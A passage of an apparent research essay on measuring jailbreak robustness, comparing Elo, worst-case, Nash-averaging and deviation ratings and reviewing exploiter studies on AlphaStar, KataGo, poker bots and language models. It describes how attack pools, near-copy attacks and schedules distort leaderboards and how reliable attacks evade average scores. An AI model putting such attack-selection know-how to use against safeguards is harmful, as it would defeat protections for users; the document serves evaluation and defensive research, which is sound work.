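Real schedules usually fall between these extremes, and so do the resulting ratings. As matches move gradually from one schedule to the other, the gap between the two defenders passes through every value from −482 to +482. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of all possible final ratings for a game its "Elotope". This set is a single point for an additive table and spreads out as the table becomes less additive. Estimating its spread requires many matches for every pairing, and most people use ratings because they don't have that much data.

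### A schedule in which one attacker dominates

Suppose attacker A breaks defender 1 in 80% of their matches and defender 2 in 20%, while attacker B does the reverse. If A supplies 90% of each defender's matches and B the other 10%, attackers break defender 1 in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of its matches, and defender 2 in 26%. If the defenders also play equally often, each attacker wins half its matches overall, so A and B get the same rating. The log-odds of 74% and 26% are 1.05 and −1.05, so defender 2 is rated 2.09 units higher, or 363 Elo points. If B supplies 90% of the matches instead, the same defender 1 is rated 363 points above defender 2.

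| A's share of each defender's matches | Defender 2's lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 84 |
| 75% | 215 |
| 90% | 363 |

With ten times as many matches, the estimate would vary less around 363, and the leaderboard would show a smaller margin of error. That margin accounts for chance in the match results, but not for the choice of opponents.

On a public website, attackers choose their own targets, so even the rating gap between attackers and defenders can reflect those choices. If attacker A makes 90% of the attacks on defender 1, which it is good at breaking, and attacker B does the same with defender 2, both defenders lose 74% of their matches and get equal ratings, 182 points below the attackers. If the attackers mostly pick the defender they're bad at breaking, the defenders are rated 182 points above them. Some rating systems also use the current ratings to pick the next match, so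 the schedule keeps changing. Hamilton and colleagues say their theorem explains why ratings in such systems may never settle.

The effect also appears among real models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models with several kinds of attack, including a single persuasive message and a tree search that keeps refining its prompts. Persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 3.00% on Opus 4.8, a gap of about 170 Elo points in Opus's favour. On tree search, the gap was under 80 points, based on the published figures. Opus 4.8 was safer against both attacks, but its overall lead would depend on the share of attempts that used persuasion.

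### Near-copies of an attacker act as extra votes

The choice of opponents still affects ratings when every attacker meets every defender equally often, because somebody has to decide what counts as one attacker. Suppose a balanced tournament includes B and nine slightly reworded versions of A. The versions of A supply 90% of every defender's matches, so defender 2 again leads by 363 points.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example with test scores. Agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task, on which C does very well, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88. C moves from last to first, even though the new task reveals almost nothing new about any of the agents.

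Near-copies of a jailbreak attack are easy to make because most attacks have adjustable settings. A benchmark that lists three templates for one attack as three attackers counts that attack three times. Adding a very weak attacker also shifts the average. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), eight attacks on three models had a mean success rate of 68.3% under one way of judging replies. Counting requests sent with no attack as a ninth method lowered the mean to 62.1%. The paper concludes that a reported average must state which cases it includes.

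Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested deliberate copying on real models. They had 17 language models answer 500 prompts and used one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge which answers were better. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first. They then gradually added copies of prompts on which it did badly, and after 250 copies its Elo ranking had fallen a long way. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, the original ranking isn't a fair assessment of the 17 models. The fall still shows the effect of copying, since only the frequency of some prompts changed.

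Copies also affect what developers work on. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly released whichever model would get the highest Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts over-represented. Developers of a defender could similarly keep improving its resistance to the most common attack in the pool, because that raises its rating fastest, and neglect a rarer attack that works.

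### An average can hide a reliable attack

Even with no duplicate opponents and a balanced schedule, a rating can miss a serious weakness. Suppose ten attackers each break defender X 10% of the time. Nine of them break defender Y 1% of the time, and the tenth breaks it 90% of the time. The averages are 10% for X and 9.9% for Y, so Y's rating is about two Elo points higher. The ratings predict that the tenth attacker will break each defender about half the time.

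An attacker who knows about the tenth method will use it, and Y will lose nine matches in ten. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) objects to averages in general because a plain average treats every opposing strategy as equally likely, whereas a real opponent will favour its strongest ones.

The simplest remedy is to score each defender by its worst result over the pool:

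$$W_j = \max_i p_{ij}.$$

This is called the minimax score because the best defender is the one with the smallest maximum. X scores 10% and Y scores 90%. Adding exact copies of an attacker doesn't change the score, and neither does changing the schedule, if every pairing has enough matches for a reliable estimate. Adding a new attacker can only worsen a defender's score or leave it unchanged, so nobody can improve a defender's standing by filling the pool with weak attacks.

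The minimax score is harder to estimate than an average, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose each of the ten attackers has a true success rate of 10% against X and plays 100 matches. The highest measured rate will be about 15% on average. A defender that has faced 100 attackers will therefore tend to look worse than an equally good one that has faced ten. Estimating the score from new matches against the attacker with the highest measured rate removes most of this bias.

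A minimax score can also be too optimistic, because attackers can combine methods. If someone tries each of the ten methods once, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one break is 65% for X and 91% for Y. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the difference for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps refining prompts against another. On the small open model Mistral-7B, the best of three PAIR templates succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%. A minimax score should therefore count a sequence of methods as an attacker if the attack budget allows one.

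### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method that ignores copies but still uses a mixture of opponents. It treats evaluation as a game. For an attack table, one player sets the probability of using each attacker to maximise the attack success rate, and the other sets the probability of using each defender to minimise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. Each defender's score is its success rate against the equilibrium mixture of attackers.

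To see how this works, add a defender 3 that both attackers break 60% of the time. If the first player chooses A with probability *q*, the success rates are:

- $0.2 + 0.6q$ against defender 1
- $0.8 - 0.6q$ against defender 2
- 0.6 against defender 3

The other player will respond with whichever defender has the lowest rate. The first player therefore wants the *q* that makes the lowest of the three rates as high as possible. Raising *q* helps against defender 1 and hurts against defender 2, so the best choice is *q* = 1/2, where those two rates are equal. The success rates against defenders 1, 2 and 3 are then 50%, 50% and 60%, which guarantees the first player at least 50%. The other player can hold the success rate to 50% by choosing defenders 1 and 2 half the time each.

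If we replace A with nine identical copies, the copies still get a total weight of one half in equilibrium, and the scores stay the same. There are now many equilibria, because the players could divide that half among the copies in many ways. Balduzzi and colleagues pick the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly, so each copy gets 1/18.

The table below compares the scores. Lower is safer.

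| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, A and B equally common | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Average, A nine times as common | 74% | 26% | 60% |
| Nash average | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Worst result | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Nash averaging ranks defender 3 last, while the minimax score ranks it first. They differ because the equilibrium lets the defending side switch between defenders 1 and 2, so an attacker never knows which one it faces. This could help a company that routes each conversation to one of two models at random. But if a company deploys a single model, attackers can find out which one it is and choose the matching attack, so the best guarantee the company can get is 60%. Nash averaging is therefore less strict than the worst-case standard, even though it involves a hostile opponent.

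Exact copies are rarer than near-copies. Liu and colleagues found that their equilibrium rankings, which use a similar idea, stayed the same when they added exact copies of the hostile prompts. That result is mathematically guaranteed only for exact copies, but the rankings changed only gradually with near-copies.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works for two sides with exactly opposed interests, which attackers and defenders don't always have. An attacker's objective may include limiting the resources it uses, and a defender's may include not refusing too many harmless requests. With more players or partly shared interests, a game can have many separate equilibria that give different scores, and finding even one can take impractically long.

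*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A hypothetical mediator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always playing the same strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff that a player would get by always playing that strategy instead. At equilibrium, the rating is zero or negative.

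Many distributions meet this condition, so the method selects among them in steps. It first makes the largest of these changes as low as possible and fixes the ratings that cannot go lower. It then does the same for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating. Each step is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly. Adding a copy of a strategy repeats an existing condition, so the ratings stay the same. Marris and colleagues prove this, and also prove that a strategy never gets a lower rating than another if it does at least as well in every situation.

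Deviation ratings add little when a table contains only attackers and defenders. Marris and colleagues show that when two sides have opposed interests, these ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant, at least when the equilibrium is unique. Deviation ratings are more useful in games with a third player. In one demonstration, two players each chose a language model and a third chose one of 18 tasks from the LiveBench benchmark. The third player's reward was the gap between the two models' scores, so it favoured tasks that separated good models from one another. Four models tied for first place, each with a different strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out on a coding task and Gemini 1.5 Pro on summarising.

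Marris's group defended such ties in a 2022 paper, arguing that a rating should group strategies that beat one another in a cycle instead of ranking them. A tie describes defenders 1 and 2 better than a 363-point lead for either. But it can also hide that they fail against different attackers, which anyone choosing between them would want to know.

### What the remedies cannot fix

All of these methods use only the attackers in the pool. If nobody had yet discovered the tenth attacker's method in the earlier example, the table would show each remaining attacker beating Y 1% of the time and X 10% of the time. Elo would rate Y 417 points above X, and Nash averaging, deviation ratings and the minimax score would also rank Y higher. No calculation on that table could show that Y is easier to break. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". The minimax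 score is therefore only a lower limit on a defender's exploitability, which researchers measure by building an opponent to beat that defender.

A very strong attacker causes the opposite problem. If we add an attacker C that breaks all three defenders 95% of the time, the equilibrium gives C all the weight, and both the Nash averages and the minimax scores become 95% for every defender. Plain averages still separate the defenders, at 65%, 65% and 72%. The 95% tie is correct in the sense that anyone who has C can easily break all three, but it hides how they compare against attackers who don't have C, or after their developers have fixed the weakness that C exploits.

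The three-player game of Marris and colleagues suggests a way to recover a ranking of the defenders. Two players would each choose a defender, and a third would earn points for finding attackers that do better against one than the other. Attacker C does equally well against all of them, so it would get no weight. The ranking would sensibly compare the defenders' remaining differences, but it would be a strange measure of robustness because it would ignore C, which nearly always works.

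Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) that Nash averaging can ignore most of the evidence. They applied it to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first place, and only four of the games received any weight. When they added a human player and a program that moved at random, a different group of four tied, and only one of the original four games still received weight. On a benchmark of 25 language models and eight tasks, the method used just two tasks. It gave 86.5% of the weight to the only task that GPT-4 hadn't won, which left GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

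Lanctot and colleagues object that when tasks are chosen adversarially, programs can be judged on only a few of them, even if many other results are available. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because attackers do look for whatever works. They also object that adding a few players can change which tests count, and this applies fully to jailbreaks. Adding a new model to a leaderboard could change the order of the existing defenders, even if there were no new attacks and those defenders had not changed.

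The ties also depend on how the method treats the scores. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces each Atari score with one of four grades and lets the opposing player choose games based on those grades. A single program, Rainbow, then comes out strongest even when the opposing player chooses games adversarially.

Small measurement errors can also change Nash averages a great deal. If the tenth attacker breaks X 11% of the time instead of 10%, it is the best attacker against both X and Y, so it gets all the weight, and the Nash averages are 11% for X and 90% for Y. If it breaks X only 9% of the time, the equilibrium gives it a weight of just 10%, and X and Y tie at 9.9%. A difference of two percentage points in one of X's results therefore moves Y's score by 80 points. With 100 matches per pairing, the standard error of a 10% success rate is three points, so luck alone could cause this change.

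Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) that Nash averaging assumes the table of success rates contains no errors. They calculated how many matches are needed to be confident of a correct ranking under α-Rank, a related method based on a model of evolution. For 20 attackers and 20 defenders whose success rates always differ by at least five percentage points, their formula requires about 8,300 matches per pairing for 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, so fewer matches may be enough, and they offer a procedure that concentrates matches on the pairings still in doubt. Still, few attack experiments run close to 8,300 matches per pairing.

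Another option is to keep the rating but also model the results it doesn't capture. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does this for ordinary games, and proves that the model's ordered and cyclic parts can be told apart. If such a model is right and has enough data, the match schedule no longer biases its estimates. But a defender's rating is still an average over a chosen set of opponents, so adding near-copies of an opponent can still change it.

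### When an average is the right measure

Copies of an attack are sometimes informative. Suppose a company's public chatbot receives 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day, and 90% of them use versions of attack A because that is what circulates online. Defender 1 would allow 7,400 breaks a day and defender 2 would allow 2,600. Defender 2 is much safer for this company, and its 363-point lead correctly reflects that. Nash averaging would rate the two defenders equal because it discards the information about which attacks are common.

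For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues defend letting the evaluator choose the weights. They propose treating each task as a voter who ranks the agents and combining the votes with an established voting rule. Some of these rules protect against copies of agents, but the group deliberately lets copies of tasks count, because evaluators can use them to give some tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues, a group that includes Lanctot, reply that protecting only against copies of agents is not enough for a public arena where anyone can submit as many prompts as they like.

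Both positions are reasonable because they concern different pools. The number of copies of an attack shows how common it is in a sample of real attempts, but in a public contest it may show only which attack was easiest to repeat, or that somebody wanted a particular model to do badly. An average from the contest would estimate the company's daily risk only if the contest's visitors used the same mix of attacks as the company's users.

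Even a well-matched average is accurate only while attackers keep behaving as they did. If the company switches to defender 2, people who relied on A will find that it usually fails, and some will look for another method. If they all move to B, the company will have 8,000 breaks a day instead of the 2,600 it expected. The average is most reliable for casual misuse, where people try whatever they have seen and then give up, but the worst result is a safer guide for attackers who keep looking until something works.

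An organiser can publish the whole cross-play matrix, with the number of matches in each cell, instead of choosing one of these scores for everybody. A company could then apply its own weights, and a security team could look up the worst result. They couldn't calculate the weighted score or the worst result from ratings fitted under one schedule, because many different matrices lead to the same ratings.

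## Experiments on game-playing programs with high ratings

A complete cross-play matrix leaves out any opponent that nobody has built. In games, researchers can build one by training a new player, known as an exploiter, solely to beat a highly rated program that has been stopped from learning. If the exploiter wins far more often than the ratings predict, the program has a weakness that its rating doesn't reflect. A better exploiter might win even more often, so each experiment gives only a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

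### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies beat one another in cycles, so a program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar in a league to prevent this.

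The league was a growing collection of frozen copies of the agents, saved during training. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 copies. All twelve started as imitations of human players and differed mainly in which opponents they played.

Three were main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and these were the players DeepMind wanted to end up with. They spent about a third of their games on ordinary self-play and most of the rest on frozen players from the whole league. The chance of drawing a frozen player *B* was proportional to

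$$(1 - w_B)^k,$$

where $w_B$ is the main agent's win rate against *B*. With *k* = 2, an opponent that wins half its games against the main agent comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth of them. The main agent therefore trains for something closer to a good minimax score than to a good average.

Three main exploiters played only against the main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and the exploiter restarted from the version trained to imitate human play. Six league exploiters played against the whole league, looking for strategies that no agent in it could beat. An exploiter only had to find a weakness, even if it was not good at StarCraft in general, and the main agents would then face that strategy in training and learn to counter it.

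### Elo and worst results in AlphaStar's ablations

Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that leave out one part of the league at a time, to see what each part contributed. They used one map, one race and shorter training. The Elo ratings came from games against a fixed pool of 57 test agents, of which 17 followed particular human strategies and 40 were early players from the full league.

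| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues use to measure exploitability, compares whole leagues rather than just their main agents. The score is the expected result when two leagues compete, each using the mixture of its players that is hardest to exploit. A league with exploiters has more specialists to include in its mixture, which probably accounts for some of the rise from 6% to 62%. Still, the leagues are in the same order in both columns, so anyone choosing a league by Elo would have chosen the right one.

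Elo was less informative about how the main agents should choose their opponents. The last column below gives each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
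| Past versions, hardest ones most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play and the half-and-half method are only 21 Elo points apart, which predicts a nearly even match. But the self-play agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself, while the half-and-half agent won at least 71% against every earlier version. Fictitious self-play did almost as well, winning at least 69%, despite a rating 376 points below plain self-play's. That doesn't show it would be hard for an outsider to exploit, because a weak agent's past versions are weak too, so the comparison between the two agents with similar ratings is more informative.

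Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of exploiters can't explain this difference. If a quarter of the players had been main agents, there would have been 63 possible groups of three with an exploiter for every group without one, but there were about 15,000 cycles with an exploiter for every cycle without one. Ratings fitted only to main agents would have looked almost perfectly consistent, because leaving out the exploiters would have removed nearly all the cycles.

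The finished agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, and earned ratings above those of 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games did not directly measure how easily AlphaStar could be exploited "under repeated play". The opponents didn't know whom they were facing, so they couldn't study AlphaStar and plan against it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of games when the agents lost their anonymity.

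Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later reviewed the published recordings of these games. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), they report that top human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun towers. They attribute this to AlphaStar rarely sending units to see what its opponent was doing. The final test had only 30 games per race, too few to show how often such attacks would work. DeepMind had already included a cannon rush among the strategies its test agents followed, but the pool may have lacked a player who could carry it out well.

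Huang and colleagues tested their program, ROA-Star, in longer series, which gave opponents a chance to adapt. It played 20 games against each of three professionals and won 10, 12 and 10.

### Later experiments with leagues

*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on two-player fighting games, measured Elo and exploitability on the same agents. League training produced ratings of 1682 for the player on the left of the screen and 1503 for the player on the right, compared with 1082 and 1164 for agents that learned independently. But new exploiters trained against the league's agents won 94% of matches on both sides. *FightLadder* still concludes that league training can improve robustness, so the higher ratings may have come with somewhat lower exploitability. Any reduction was small in practice, because people could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing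 low kicks.

A high rating can also fail to carry over to ordinary opponents that aren't trying to exploit anything. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game with hidden cards and compared several training recipes. The same recipe did best against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but it finished near the bottom when the trained agents played one another. Its agents had played nearly 60% of their late training games against fixed opponents with very different styles, about twice the share in one of the rival recipes. This seems to have improved their results against outsiders but worsened their results against the other trained agents. Both rankings are correct, but only the one based on outside opponents would help someone who expects to face outsiders.

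### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more "visits", which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would have an Elo rating of about 4500 on a list where the best human had 3845.

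Wang and colleagues trained exploiters, which they call adversaries, against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could send positions to this network but could not read its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

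A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness, which the unpatched version also had.

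The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits, which make it far stronger than humans, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

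Otherwise the adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. After more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS, its rank was around 17 kyu, which is also novice level. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats strong humans, even novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A rating based only on its games against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo and over 1,200 points above the best human.

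One such opponent hardly affects KataGo's rating. Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 equally strong opponents equally often and beats each 99% of the time. If the adversary joins the pool and wins 97% of its games against KataGo, KataGo's rating falls by only about 16 points.

Under the spinning-top argument of Czarnecki and colleagues, contests between very strong Go players should be mostly transitive. Wang and colleagues see the cycle as evidence against this expectation. A defender of the argument could reply that the narrow tip of the spinning top represents nearly perfect play, and that KataGo is further from perfection than its rating suggested. On either view, KataGo's superhuman rating did not guarantee it a place in that tip.

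Different versions of KataGo also had different weaknesses. Late in its training, the adversary that used the passing trick won almost every game against the strongest version but only about 22% against a weaker, older one, reversing the two versions' ranking. An adversary trained on the older version did better against it. At one stage of training, the ring-capturing adversary's predecessor did badly against a very early version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues think this version often escaped the trap without detecting it, by making unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

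The weakness extended beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several leading programs.

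KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Three years of ordinary games had given KataGo a very high rating without revealing that a novice-level player could beat it.

### New attacks on hardened Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of the ring attack. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the versions trained on these positions. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version with 4,096 visits.

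In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In the first of these others, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would learn to resist the attack without forgetting how to play Go. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

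All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives results for the first two, with the computing power needed to train each attacker shown as a share of the power used to train the defender.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
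| Hardened KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Hardened KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Hardened KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine-round defender | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

Most of the new attackers still captured rings, with small variations in the stones inside them. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time used a new tactic, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The transformer-based program lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attacker, even with 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues report was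 more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

The nine-round experiment also matched attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. With enough search, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and each attacker did well against earlier defenders. Ratings computed from these games would show both sides improving steadily. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits.

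Hardening also made the defender worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The original KataGo would therefore get the higher rating from ordinary games, even though it loses 97% of its games against a novice-level adversary.

Whether these defences worked depends on the definition of robustness. Tseng and colleagues use three. A program is human-robust if nobody can make it lose through blunders that a human would not make. None of the programs met this standard, since an amateur could avoid all the traps. Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games, which resembles the effort needed for a first break. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because an attack that needs less computing power may exist. The third definition is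 how quickly a program overcomes an attack when it gets more time to think.

The defences brought some improvement on the last two measures. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the attacker that coped better with deep search took 26% as much compute to train as the defender, compared with 10% for the original attack. These gains would help against an attacker with limited compute, but less so once a successful attack became public, because Pelrine could also reproduce several of the new attacks by hand.

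### Poker programs that lose more than folding every hand

Poker allows an unusually clear comparison between tournament results and exploitability because both use the same unit. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs won or lost their matches against each other by fewer than 24 of these units.

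To test the programs, Lisý and Bowling wrote an exploiter called local best response. It starts by treating all the tested program's possible pairs of cards as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it queries the program for the probability of that action with each pair, and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected winnings, under the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again. Because it plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower limit on how much the best possible opponent could win against the program.

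| Program | Largest measured loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Programs that came within 24 units of each other in competition could each lose more than 3,000 units per hand to this exploiter. They would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less to the exploiter. These losses are lower limits, so a better exploiter might reverse that order again. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't available in time for testing.

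The programs were vulnerable largely because they treated groups of similar hands as the same hand, to make the game small enough to solve. The exploiter used its exact cards. It won most of its money even when it stuck to bet sizes that the programs had planned for, so the grouping of cards was mainly to blame. All three top programs followed this general approach and none was built to exploit their shared mistakes, which may explain why their matches were so close.

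The last row of the table also shows that a worst-case (minimax) score can reward a player for refusing to play. A program that folds every hand is less exploitable than all four competition programs, although it would come last in any tournament.

### When an exploiter fails

An exploiter may fail because the defender is strong or because the exploiter is weak, and the win rate alone can't distinguish the two. Vinyals and colleagues observed that AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, but suspected that the exploiters were too weak. They argued that free exploration might no longer find a winning strategy once the main agents were strong. Exploiters that had to pursue particular strategies found more weaknesses, so at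 least part of the apparent robustness had come from poor attackers.

The same thing happened in Go, where Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, three of which produced defenders that their own attackers struggled to beat. The final attacker later beat all of these defenders, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

In poker, the result depended on how Lisý and Bowling configured the exploiter. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 units per hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. The early version bet too much before it had enough information about the hand. Against another program, which used exact cards but only a few bet sizes, the exploiter lost 536 units per hand when limited to the same bets. A perfect exploiter under those limits would have won 90. The exploiter won 2,403 when it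 had more bet sizes and bet only in the last two rounds, so the first test alone would have made this program look safe when it was not.

A trained exploiter isn't always more dangerous than a simple opponent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied agents that compete for a shared resource, and scored their exploitability on a scale where 1 is a fair outcome and 6 means no protection. Agents scored between 1.20 and 1.51 after league training, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 after training against one fixed opponent. But the trained exploiter behind these scores could be deterred, and when competition was fierce, it gained less than an opponent that always claimed the resource, whatever the consequences.

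This makes encouraging results hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a version with little training but only 0.25 against later ones. Self-play may well have made Solly harder to exploit, and the poker and Go results don't rule that out. But the exploiters may also have fallen further short of the best possible opponent as Solly improved. Stronger exploiters, several independent training runs and a few simple fixed strategies would help distinguish these explanations.

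### How far the results apply to language models

A pool of opponents can lack the one that would expose a player's weakness, and this problem is the most likely to carry over to language models. KataGo's usual opponents were people trying to play good Go, and the leading poker programs were all designed in similar ways. Public jailbreak contests could have the same problem if most visitors copy the same few tricks, because a model that stops those tricks would earn a high rating even if other attacks would work.

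Resistance to a known attack also seems a poor guide to resistance against variations on it. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary with little compute, but then lost to a slight variation on the same attack. Success against a harder target does not guarantee success against an easier one either. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), automated attackers tried to extract a password from language models at successive levels of protection, and methods that worked on higher levels did poorly on some lower ones.

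Each game of Go has one agreed result, so lenient judging can't explain an exploiter's win against KataGo. A surprisingly high attack success rate against a language model, however, may partly reflect judging errors.

The roles in Go and jailbreaking also differ. A Go player must both attack and defend, so a specialist like the ring-capturing adversary loses to novices because its general play is poor. A jailbreaker only attacks, so it can keep using a single reliable method, and its rating falls only if it meets defenders on which the method fails. For language models, the closest parallel to the three-player cycle in Go is the rank reversal between versions of KataGo.

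Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and because strong play and robust play have the same aim. On that view, language models should be harder to protect, since they accept almost any text and must help with harmless requests while refusing harmful ones. A model that refuses everything resembles the poker program that always folds, so a robustness score needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so a 97% win rate against KataGo doesn't predict how often attacks on any language model would succeed.

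Access may be the biggest practical difference between attacking these programs and attacking a language model. The ring-capturing adversary needed about a million training games against a frozen opponent whose network it could query freely. An attacker can do something similar to a language model with downloadable weights, but a company that hosts its own model can limit queries, close accounts and change the model. These measures make a new weakness harder to find but offer less protection once someone has found it. Pelrine, who had read the records of the adversary's games, beat a program that the adversary had never played.

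## Ratings over time in chess, self-play and attacker–defender training

KataGo did not change while attackers trained against it, but in a public contest, or in training where attackers and defenders learn from each other, both sides keep changing. If a defender's rating rises from 1500 to 1600, the defender may have become more robust, its attackers may have become weaker, or the rating scale may have shifted.

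### Where rating points come from

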